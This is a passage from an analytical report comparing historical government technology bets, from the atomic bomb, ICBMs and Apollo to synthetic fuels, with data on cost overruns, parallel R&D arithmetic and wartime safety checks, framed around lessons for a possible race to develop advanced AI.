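A clear target helped ASCI's managers, but it doesn't explain why the US government agreed to pay for the computers. Political scientists have several explanations for such decisions, based on where proposals come from, how threatened a country feels, whether its armed services want the new weapon, and how its leaders treat scientists.

### Proposals from below, orders from above

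Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* compares American and Soviet decisions on nuclear weapons. He found that American innovation came "from the bottom", where researchers and military officials thought of new weapons and promoted them. In the centralised Soviet system it came "from the top", in response to foreign developments. His evidence includes weapons designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence, documents from the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Khrushchev's taped reminiscences. If he is right, American bets should begin with lobbying by specialists, and Soviet bets should follow American ones.

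Some large American bets began with advocates lobbying the government. Refugee physicists lobbied Roosevelt for the bomb, and Gardner and von Neumann lobbied the Air Force for Atlas. The Soviet government followed American moves when it expanded its bomb programme after Hiroshima and approved a Moon landing three years after Kennedy's speech. But the R-7 was not a reply to Atlas, and Korolev had to campaign for it much as von Neumann did for Atlas. Apollo, by contrast, began with Kennedy, who wanted a way to beat the Soviets in space and asked his advisers to find one.

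### Threats abroad and quarrels at home

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, compares whole countries instead of single weapons. His book *The Politics of Innovation* argues that domestic institutions and policies do not determine how innovative a country is. Georgia Tech quotes him explaining that new technology creates winners and losers, and that the losers use politics to slow it down. A serious foreign threat can overcome their resistance, because a threatened country has to pay for strategic imports or make the goods itself. Taylor calls this condition "creative insecurity". According to the definition quoted in a review of the book, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), it is the amount by which economic and military threats from abroad exceed the dangers of rivalry at home.

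In lecture slides, Taylor (2018) shows that countries facing higher levels of external threat had higher innovation rates between 1975 and 1995. He ranks threats from no military action, through threats and displays of force, up to war. The relationship is modest. His chart's scale stops at a correlation of 0.35, and even that would account for only about 12 percent of the variation between countries. Causation could also run the other way, since technologically advanced countries are better able to use force abroad.

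The theory fits the American refusal of 1947, when the war was over and the Air Force was fighting for a shrinking budget. It also fits the rush of spending after Sputnik. It fits Germany badly, because the army gave up on uranium just as its position in Russia became dangerous. Severe danger can make a government less willing to wait for an unproven technology.

### Services that prefer their old weapons

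Beard (1976), in *Developing the ICBM*, treats the Air Force's attachment to bombers as a case of bureaucratic politics. On this view, an established service will resist a new weapon that threatens its main weapon, so the push has to come from outside the service. Bair, in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, agrees that the first push did not come through military channels. He lists the missile's competition with manned bombers for missions and resources among the possible reasons.

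The resistance did not last. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* reports that General Thomas White, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, gave the ICBM top priority in May 1954 over the heated objection of Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers. White won soon after the lighter warhead had strengthened his case, and that timing supports Gainor's explanation over Beard's.

Rivalry between military services can also speed up a bet, because a service may build a weapon it dislikes to stop another service from getting it. The Army insisted that any missile launched from the ground belonged to the ground forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force received responsibility for long-range missiles at least three times, in 1947, 1950 and 1955.

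### Leaders who leave scientists alone

Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* examines how quickly states succeed once they have decided to build a nuclear bomb. He found 17 states that had made a dedicated attempt. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years, and Iran's outcome was still open. The later states' poorer record is odd because the science had become better known and most of them already had experience running a research reactor.

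Hymans attributes the decline to management. Building a bomb requires thousands of technical workers to be enthusiastic and meticulous, and they work best when leaders respect their professional standards. Where state institutions are weak, nothing stops a leader from interfering, which ruins the project. Hymans predicts that states run by rules and offices will build bombs faster than "neo-patrimonial" states, where power depends on personal ties to the ruler.

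Hymans's figures should be read with caution. The three later successes took 18, 5 and 29 years. Without North Korea, the slowest, the average falls from 17 years to 11.5, which is still longer than before 1970. Hymans also removed Argentina from the original list of cases and added Yugoslavia and Syria, but the original list would still show only three successes in nine later attempts. A larger problem is that the perfect early record covers only the seven states that had committed themselves, which included most of the world's great powers. It leaves out Germany and Japan, whose wartime research never became a dedicated attempt.

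The Soviet Union is an awkward case for his argument. It built a bomb in four years under Stalin, who was known for interfering in professionals' work, although Ord notes that spying is often thought to have saved it one or two years. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), which discusses the book, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that the evidence shows meddling leaders caused the failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is an obvious alternative explanation, since it made equipment harder to buy and secrecy more necessary.

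### Thirteen decisions compared

These theories suggest features to look for in individual decisions. In nine of the cases below, the state bet heavily, and in four it declined to bet. Two of those four need a short introduction.

Britain began developing Blue Streak, a missile that could reach the Soviet Union from British soil, in the mid-1950s. It used liquid fuel and would have been launched from fixed sites, so the chiefs of staff feared that a Soviet attack would destroy it on the ground. Harold Macmillan's government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile carried by bombers. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962.

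OGAS was a plan for a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began promoting it in 1962 and won a hearing from Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. The statistics agency and the finance ministry opposed the plan. In October 1970 the Politburo approved a much reduced version, and the ministries kept building separate systems.

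Each cell in the comparison follows one of these rules. "No" means that neither description applies.

| Feature | "Yes" | "Partly" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived rival | People involved in the decision believed another country was working on the same technology | They felt a more general rivalry |
| Access to the leader | A technical expert put the case to the head of government | The case reached a minister, general or agency head |
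| One manager with priority | One person or office ran the project and had first call on scarce resources | One office ran it, but without lasting priority or full control |
| Shielded budget | The project escaped the usual financial scrutiny | It had some exemptions |
| Several routes | One sponsor paid for at least two technical routes to the goal | Separate organisations each had their own route |
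| Independent review | Experts with no stake in the project reviewed it before the decision | The reviewers had a stake, or were mainly officials |

Applied to the thirteen decisions, the rules give the following results.

| Decision | Rival | Access | One manager | Shielded budget | Several routes | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
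| V-2, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Worked, little military value |
| Atlas, 1954 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Worked |
| R-7, 1954 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Worked, poor weapon |
| Apollo, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Worked |
| N1 Moon rocket, 1964 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Fell short |
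| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Fell short |
| ASCI, mid-1990s | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Worked, a year late |
| German bomb, 1942 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Declined |
| US missile MX-774, 1947 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Declined |
| Blue Streak, 1960 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Declined |
| OGAS, 1970 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Declined |

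Some cells are close calls. Atlas gets "Partly" for access because von Neumann's committee reported to the Air Force in 1954, and President Eisenhower gave the missile top national priority only later. Air Force/Space Digest credits that priority with helping to cut red tape. The V-2 gets "Partly" for several routes because the German air force was developing its own flying bomb, the V-1. The American bomb gets "Yes" for access because of one man, Vannevar Bush. According to Ord, Bush told the other scientists not to discuss or suggest policy, and a petition that Szilard and 69 colleagues addressed to President Truman in July 1945 never reached him.

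### Boldness and success

Access to powerful people is the only feature present, at least partly, in all nine heavy bets. It is also present in three of the four refusals, so it looks more like a condition for getting a hearing than a cause of betting heavily. Glushkov, for example, reached the Soviet prime minister but still lost to the finance ministry.

A specific rival is a better candidate, since six of the nine bets get a full "Yes" for a perceived rival, compared with one of the four refusals. But if the seven Yeses were assigned at random among the thirteen cases, six or more would still fall on the bets about one time in five. ASCI also shows that a government can bet heavily with no rival in view if its deadline comes from something else.

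None of the refused projects had a single manager with priority or a shielded budget. This is weak evidence about why governments refused them, because governments usually grant these things after deciding to go ahead. Groves, for example, took over the bomb project almost a year after Roosevelt told Bush to investigate it.

Of the nine bets, all four with a single strong manager reached their technical goal, while the two without one, the N1 and Strategic Computing, did not. This is the clearest pattern in the table, and it fits historians' accounts of quarrelling bureaus and repeated reorganisations in those two programmes. It is still statistically weak, because six of the nine bets worked. Four bets picked at random would all be successes about 12 percent of the time, and the chance of finding such a pattern in at least one of six columns is higher. The R-7's "Yes" for a strong manager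 is also debatable, since Korolev, who led it, depended on other designers he could not command. If it became "Partly", only three bets would have a clear "Yes", and three picked at random would all be successes 24 percent of the time.

Funding several approaches at once does not reliably separate the successes from the failures. Strategic Computing did so and still failed, while Apollo succeeded without it. Having alternatives may make it easier to cancel a project, however. The Air Force could drop MX-774 because it still had two winged missiles, and Macmillan could drop Blue Streak because Britain still had bombers. Access to the leader does not predict success either. Dornberger and Korolev both had it, but Dornberger's V-2 was an expensive weapon of little use and Korolev's N1 rocket never completed a flight.

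Only the American bomb project has a clear "Yes" for independent review, so nobody can tell from these cases whether such review makes a government bolder or more cautious.

### How far thirteen cases can be trusted

The sample is small and the coding is loose. Twenty-nine of the 78 cells are "Partly" and three are "Unclear", and another historian could reasonably change many of them. Hindsight also affects the coding, and the American bomb has a perfect row partly because everyone knows it worked. An observer in the summer of 1942 would have seen an army officer moving too slowly, four competing processes and no working reactor.

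The cases also influenced each other, so they amount to well under thirteen independent tests. Convair's work on MX-774 led to Atlas, Apollo took managers from the Air Force's missile programme, and the N1 and Strategic Computing were both responses to foreign projects. Five of the nine bets were American, so features that look like causes of success may just be features of the United States, including its wealth.

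Ord argues that some individuals may each have changed the date of the atomic bomb by a year or more. Briggs, for example, kept the British report to himself, and Groves was a fast administrator. Ord admits that his list is subjective and favours people whose actions happened to matter. But if he is even partly right, two countries with identical institutions could make opposite decisions because of who held one job.

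### Did the bets rest on imaginary races?

Some writers on AI risk argue that the United States twice sprinted towards a dangerous weapon because its experts were wrong about an enemy. The argument has four steps:

1. The scientists who promoted the atomic bomb, and the analysts who warned of a missile gap, believed that they were racing a totalitarian enemy.
2. The enemy was not sprinting. Germany turned down a large bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build up a large force of early ICBMs.
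3. Without the experts' advocacy and labour, the United States would not have sprinted.
4. The main effect was therefore to bring the weapons forward, the bomb by perhaps ten years and the ICBM by about five, and to make the arms race worse.

These writers conclude that a country should sprint to develop a technology only if it is highly confident that a rival is doing so. They also advise experts to be wary of secrecy, which can hide evidence that there is no race.

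There is strong evidence that the experts held these beliefs. Otto Frisch said he had continued with the idea of a bomb because "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at RAND in the late 1950s, later called the fear of Soviet missiles among its staff an illusion. But at the time, he and another young colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

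Whether the race with Germany was imaginary depends on the date. Ord does not address this argument directly, but he reaches a different judgment, that racing Germany to the bomb was reasonable given what the scientists knew. He cites Germany's early start and a German reactor experiment in April 1942 that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. The scientists most feared that Hitler alone would have the bomb, and building one first was a sensible protection against that. Ord grants that signs of American work also slightly accelerated the German programme.

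Ord goes further and says that the German threat was serious even in hindsight. This claim is less convincing because it relies on his high figure for the cost of the V-2, and Popp and colleagues disagree with him about what German industry could have built.

Ord also reports that although fear of Germany was a main reason for the American and British programmes, both countries did surprisingly little spying on German nuclear research. The Americans made a great effort only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Roosevelt could reasonably fear a German bomb in October 1941, when the German army was still paying for the research. It is harder to defend spending most of $2 billion over the next three years without a serious attempt to check.

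The claim that the experts' fears caused the sprint is plausible for the bomb, though nobody can test it. For missiles it is mostly wrong, because the decision to build Atlas came well before the missile gap. Neither the ten-year nor the five-year estimate deserves much confidence.

Both programmes continued after the United States learned that its rival was not ahead. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb project to deter, and he left Los Alamos, the only scientist to resign for that reason. By then the project had acquired other purposes. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. In 1961 the United States likewise continued its missile build-up after the gap had disappeared. Checking a rival's progress is therefore most useful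 before the factories are built.

Other mistaken races support the argument. In the mid-1950s American analysts expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a force of more than 2,500. The Soviets produced only 93 of the type that had caused the alarm. In the 1970s Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were secretly keeping biological weapons, which President Nixon had given up in 1969, and built a huge programme of their own. But governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take about ten years, and it took four. Nobody has counted how often fears of a rival prove right, so these examples cannot show that such fears are usually false.

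A rival may also have different priorities. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against treating AI as a symmetric contest, because China currently puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on the frontier breakthroughs American companies emphasise.

### Who controlled past technologies

Companies developed many important technologies without state direction, and governments can benefit from projects they do not run. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, collects 35 American innovations to see how often the government was in charge. It counts a project as government-led only if the government both decided whether and when to start or stop development and acquired the result, so funding or regulation alone does not qualify.

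They sorted the innovations into five reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble the one a forecaster cares about.

| Reference class | What it includes | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1 percent of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build | 63% |
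| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies that spread across the economy and have many uses | 40% |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant, widely cited American AI models | 23% |

The answer ranges from less than a quarter to more than three quarters, depending on what one thinks the new technology resembles. Advanced AI could belong to all five classes. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney weighted the classes equally in a simple regression, they estimated a 59 percent chance that the government would lead the development of a very advanced AI system. Their 90 percent interval, from 21 to 88 percent, is too wide to rule out much.

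Anderson-Samways's earlier set of about 28 cases, covering 1880 to 2023, gives a lower figure of 28 percent under a looser definition of control. The US government controlled about 35 percent of the set's technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent of those from other years. It controlled three of the eight most expensive technologies and about a quarter of the rest. These differences are in the direction Taylor's theory would predict, but each depends on a handful of cases.

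The 78 percent figure for megaprojects describes who led the ones that went ahead. It doesn't measure how often governments accept proposals for them, because a project is counted only after someone has paid for it. Blue Streak and OGAS would therefore not qualify even if they had been American.

Choosing a class also means taking a position on how the technology works, and that position matters more than any percentage in the table. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies are unlike the atomic bomb, which had one hard step that a government could control. If AI is instead an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military secrets without taking over the whole industry.

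Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed their historical data to six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy. They asked the participants how likely it was that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system appeared in the United States by 2035. The average answer was 34 percent, and the participants' final estimates were very close to those they had made before seeing the data.

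## How often large bets on new technology pay off

The thirteen decisions compared above are all well documented, and several are famous, so they cannot show how often such bets work. Measuring that requires collecting projects regardless of outcome and comparing what their sponsors promised with what happened. Researchers have done this mostly for civilian projects, such as chemical plants, power stations and computer systems.

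### RAND's pioneer plants

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy wanted to know whether plants could make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale at a reasonable price. Cost estimates kept rising, so it paid the RAND Corporation to find out why. Few such plants existed, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examined 44 comparable chemical, oil and minerals plants that private companies had built in North America. Most used some technology that was new to commercial operation. The 34 participating companies chose the plants themselves, although RAND asked them not to pick any solely because it had missed its targets.

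The researchers had 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of planning. They divided each estimate by the final cost, after adjusting for inflation and removing the effects of strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in the plant's intended output.

| Stage of the estimate | Number of estimates | Average share of final cost | Range planners usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
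| 0 (during research) | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
| 1 | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| 2 | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| 3 | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

A plant whose first estimate was 49 percent of its final cost cost about twice what its planners had expected. Bad luck explains little of the gap, because the outside events that the researchers adjusted for accounted for only about a quarter of it.

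Most of the rest depended on how much of the plant was new and how well the company had defined it. Merrow and colleagues scored definition from 2, for finished engineering on a site the company knew in detail, to 8, for almost no engineering and no site. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Every extra ten percentage points of the budget spent on new technology lowered the ratio of estimated to final cost by about 3 points. Each step towards poorer definition lowered it by 4 points, or by more than 6 if the process was still in research.

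For an otherwise average plant with no new technology and a definition score of 2, the equation predicts that the estimate will be 97 percent of the final cost. For an otherwise average plant that is still in research, has a definition score of 7 and spends half its budget on new technology, the predicted figure is 45 percent, so the plant would cost more than twice its estimate. Poor definition accounts for more of this gap than the new technology does, but the two are hard to separate because a company can't finish designing a plant around a process it doesn't yet understand.

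Under concurrency, a programme commits money while it is still poorly defined, so these results also suggest what the practice costs. K-25 would have scored badly on both counts. The Manhattan Project's original estimate was about 7 percent of its final cost, lower than any figure Merrow and colleagues report. Their lowest are just under 20 percent.

The equation explains 83 percent of the variation in the ratio, but that figure probably makes the equation look better than it is, because the researchers tried many other variables on the same data before choosing the final ones, and several estimates often came from one plant. They warned companies not to assume that the exact coefficients would apply elsewhere.

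Planners also usually assumed that a plant would run at 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity, but in the second half of their first year, 22 of the 43 plants with production data fell short of 85 percent, and about a quarter produced less than half their design capacity. Each process step that was new to commercial use cut output by about 10 percentage points, while plant size made no difference.

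This sample included only finished plants. Earlier in the same research, RAND had examined ten energy plants, and the cost estimates for all ten had risen sharply. Companies had built only four of them, and three of those performed poorly.

### Flyvbjerg's data on large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford, has built a much larger collection, which covers about 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. His *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) found that nine in ten megaprojects, the very largest kind, went over budget, and that this record had not improved in 70 years. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), his co-author says that just under half of projects in general come in on budget, 8.5 percent are on budget and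 on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the promised benefits. The last figure is a poor guide to how many projects are worth doing, since it excludes even a useful railway that opens a month late.

A minority of projects accounts for much of the average overrun. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, found that computing projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, although the most common result was close to the estimate. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes Flyvbjerg's finding that 18 percent of such projects overrun by more than half, and that these overrun by 447 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives 80 percent, the entire average overrun, so the other projects must come in roughly on budget as a group. A finance ministry that adds 80 percent to every budget will therefore usually set aside too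 much and occasionally far too little.

Overruns also vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power plants overran their budgets by 120 percent on average, hydroelectric dams by 75 percent, wind farms by 13 percent and solar farms by 1 percent. Flyvbjerg argues that this is because a solar farm repeats one small, tested unit many times, while each nuclear plant is its own complicated design. Researchers at Boston University who studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries also concluded that wind and solar carry less construction risk. K-25 also repeated one unit thousands of times, but that unit was untested when construction began.

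A fixed deadline seems to make overruns worse. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), every Olympic Games has gone over budget, by 159 percent on average. Organisers cannot postpone the opening ceremony or leave out the stadium, so they have to solve any problem by spending more. A state that believes it is in a race sets itself a similar deadline.

Flyvbjerg's percentages are not directly comparable with RAND's. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) measures overruns from the final decision to invest. By then planners know much more than they did during research, when RAND's companies made their worst estimates. Most of the paper's 11,011 projects also used technology that already worked.

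### Supersonic airliners, breeder reactors and synthetic fuels

*The Technology Pork Barrel*, by Cohen, Noll and Banks, examined the value of six American programmes: communications satellites, the space shuttle, solar cells, a supersonic airliner, a breeder reactor and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen summarised the results for a journalist, Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. She said communications satellites had paid off handsomely, solar cells were a technical success but hadn't produced much of an industry, and the other four programmes were failures.

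Cohen doesn't call a programme a failure just because it made no money. A government may reasonably pay to find out whether a technology works, but it should change course once the technology seems unlikely to work, and in four of the six programmes it didn't. Six programmes are too few for a reliable success rate, and the verdicts can change. Solar power has become a huge industry since the book appeared in 1991.

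President Kennedy proposed an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American announced that it was taking options on Concorde, the British and French rival. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings could swing back in flight, but abandoned it in 1968 because the mechanism was too heavy. Congress cut off funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Britain and France continued with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

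The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee was meant to demonstrate a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise*, the Atomic Energy Commission argued for breeders with a forecast of 1,000 reactors. The Commission assumed that electricity demand would keep growing fast, that uranium was scarce and that utilities would keep ordering ordinary reactors, which they were enlarging rapidly in the 1960s. By 1975, according to Cohen, none of these assumptions still held. The government kept trying to build Clinch River for another eight years. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Clinch River* (1982), an attack on the project, that the debate had shifted from commercial prospects to national pride.

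In response to the oil crises of the 1970s, Congress created a corporation in 1980 to support synthetic fuel plants that private companies considered too risky. RAND calculated that a $1.6 billion shale plant could earn a normal return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel if it ran at 85 percent of capacity, but would need more than $60 if it ran at 50 percent. Oil fell to around $15 in 1986, so even a plant that ran perfectly would have lost money. The corporation closed that year.

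### Why local jobs keep a programme alive

Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country. Members of Congress could see exactly which jobs their districts would lose if the project were cancelled, while the savings would be spread thinly over all taxpayers. New forecasts of uranium prices did not change these incentives.

The problem is worse because the evidence against a programme becomes clear only after construction has created jobs and contracts. During research, the programme employs few people and is easy to stop, but nobody yet knows enough to justify stopping it. Cohen told Michaud that managers know small science projects are easy to cut, so they protect a project by making it so big that "it becomes a monster in its own right".

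The large project can then take money from research that might have improved it. The government cut other breeder research to pay for Clinch River, and took money from space science to cover the shuttle's overruns. Cohen proposed separating the science budget from the technology development budget, because officials mostly trade off spending within a single budget. The jobs a project supports delay its cancellation more often than they prevent it, since Congress eventually ended the airliner, the breeder and the synthetic fuels corporation.

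### Spending as a share of the economy

Too little government spending may not explain why the energy programmes failed. Stine compares federal research on energy technology with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two programmes on which Levin and Maas base their yardstick for AI.

| Programme | Total in 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
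| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research had the largest total funding but the smallest peak. Between 1975 and 1980 it received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average, so a lack of money does not fully explain the difference in results. Stine points to two other differences. The bomb and Moon programs each had a single goal, while energy research had to provide a variety of sources, protect the environment and produce something commercially competitive. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so they did not have to be sold to utilities once they worked.

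The civilian data are a poor guide to the value of a military bet. By RAND's measure, the Manhattan Project's first budget was a fiasco, but that measure leaves out the wartime value of getting a weapon early. It also leaves out benefits elsewhere, such as the computers IBM developed from Stretch. These benefits are hard to count fairly because the government might have produced more by spending the same money directly on research.

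Some bets, like the American atomic bomb project, are worth making mainly to stop a rival from having a monopoly. Like insurance, such a bet can be worthwhile even if the rival never succeeds. But the sponsors of almost any programme can make this argument, and its strength depends on how likely the rival is to succeed.

### The arithmetic of parallel routes

If a state funds n routes at once, each with an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five routes with a 30 percent chance each, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

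Routes are rarely independent. Suppose all five depend on one condition that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 60 percent chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each route still has a 30 percent chance on its own, but the chance that at least one works is much lower than if the routes were independent.

| Number of routes | Independent: chance of success | Added by the last route | Shared condition: chance of success | Added by the last route |
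|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 | 42% | 12 |
| 3 | 66% | 14.7 | 47% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 76% | 10.3 | 48.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 83% | 7.2 | 49.5% | 0.8 |

Another route is worth funding if the chance of success it adds, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. A fifth independent route adds 7.2 percentage points, so success must be worth about 14 times the route's cost, or about 130 times with the shared condition. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, counts five American routes to bomb material in 1942, each expected to cost about $100 million. At that price, the fifth was worth funding only if the bomb was worth more than about $1.4 billion in the first case and $13 billion in the second.

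Separate bets often depend on the same conditions. The Atlas and Titan missiles, for example, both needed the light thermonuclear warhead, and cheap oil ruined the economic case for every synthetic fuel process at once.

Parallel work can also provide information before the largest spending begins. Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, developed this idea in a 1959 memorandum and a 1961 article. In his example, which Scherer reworks, an air force wants a new fighter. It builds n prototypes in parallel and then develops the best. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design in tests. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while any other needs another $100 million and 50 months. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

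| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

When the air force develops rival prototypes in parallel, the second more than pays for itself because it often saves the air force from developing a bad design. The third is worthwhile only because it saves time, and the fourth costs more than it saves. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel development works best when the state wants a large technical advance, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions but not the third, because it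 built its rival processes at full size.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the cheaper option of building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once is better only if each month saved is worth more than about $0.5 million. A state that fears a rival puts a higher value on each month saved, so a state that overestimates its rival will tend to fund too many approaches at once.

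## What accident inquiries and safety records show about racing

A government that places a high value on each month saved has a reason to skip a test or postpone a repair. Accident inquiries, declassified reports and injury statistics give some idea of how often governments did so when a rival seemed close. The Manhattan Project was the most hurried programme of all, but it was in some ways surprisingly careful.

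### The check on igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would heat the air to temperatures never before reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse and heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to tell Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed further experiments. Compton recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. But he and Oppenheimer also feared a German bomb, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how they continued the work while trying to assess the danger.

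Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a runaway reaction was very low. The fullest surviving calculation is in a classified report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Burning can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. The air loses heat mostly through its electrons, which emit X-rays that pass straight out. The worst plausible reaction turns two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and helium. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller's group assumed that every sufficiently hard collision led to fusion.

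Even on that assumption, the air always lost heat at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. The ratio was that low only at billions of degrees, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature. The online essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* calculates that the first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. It replies to an OpenAI researcher who had cited the episode as an example of recklessness in a race.

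Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists had already answered the question of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By that month Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). President Truman wanted the test result because he was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, but there is no sign that this rushed the ignition check, which had been done three years earlier.

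Secrecy prevented any external review of the check, as Ord points out, and the reviewers all wanted the bomb to work. He suggests the project could have appointed one group to argue against proceeding and another to repeat the analysis independently. The project went ahead without the experiments Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary. Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion only in the early 1950s, and did not tell the young physicists using it what the data were for. They found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

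Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds no basis for such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. It ends with a call for more work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

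### Spare capacity at Hanford

DuPont designed Hanford's B Reactor to run at 250 million watts, more than a million times the power of Fermi's Chicago reactor. The trial reactor at Oak Ridge used air cooling and the Hanford reactor used water, so the trial could not test the whole design, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*. The B Reactor took just 11 months to build (Gerber, 1995).

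Soon after the reactor started up in September 1944, its power fell to zero. Some hours later it rose, then fell again. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the changes, and the physicist John Wheeler suggested that fission was producing radioactive iodine, which decays into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely strongly. As the xenon built up, it stopped the chain reaction. The xenon then decayed within hours, and the reaction could start again. Fermi calculated that more uranium would overcome the effect.

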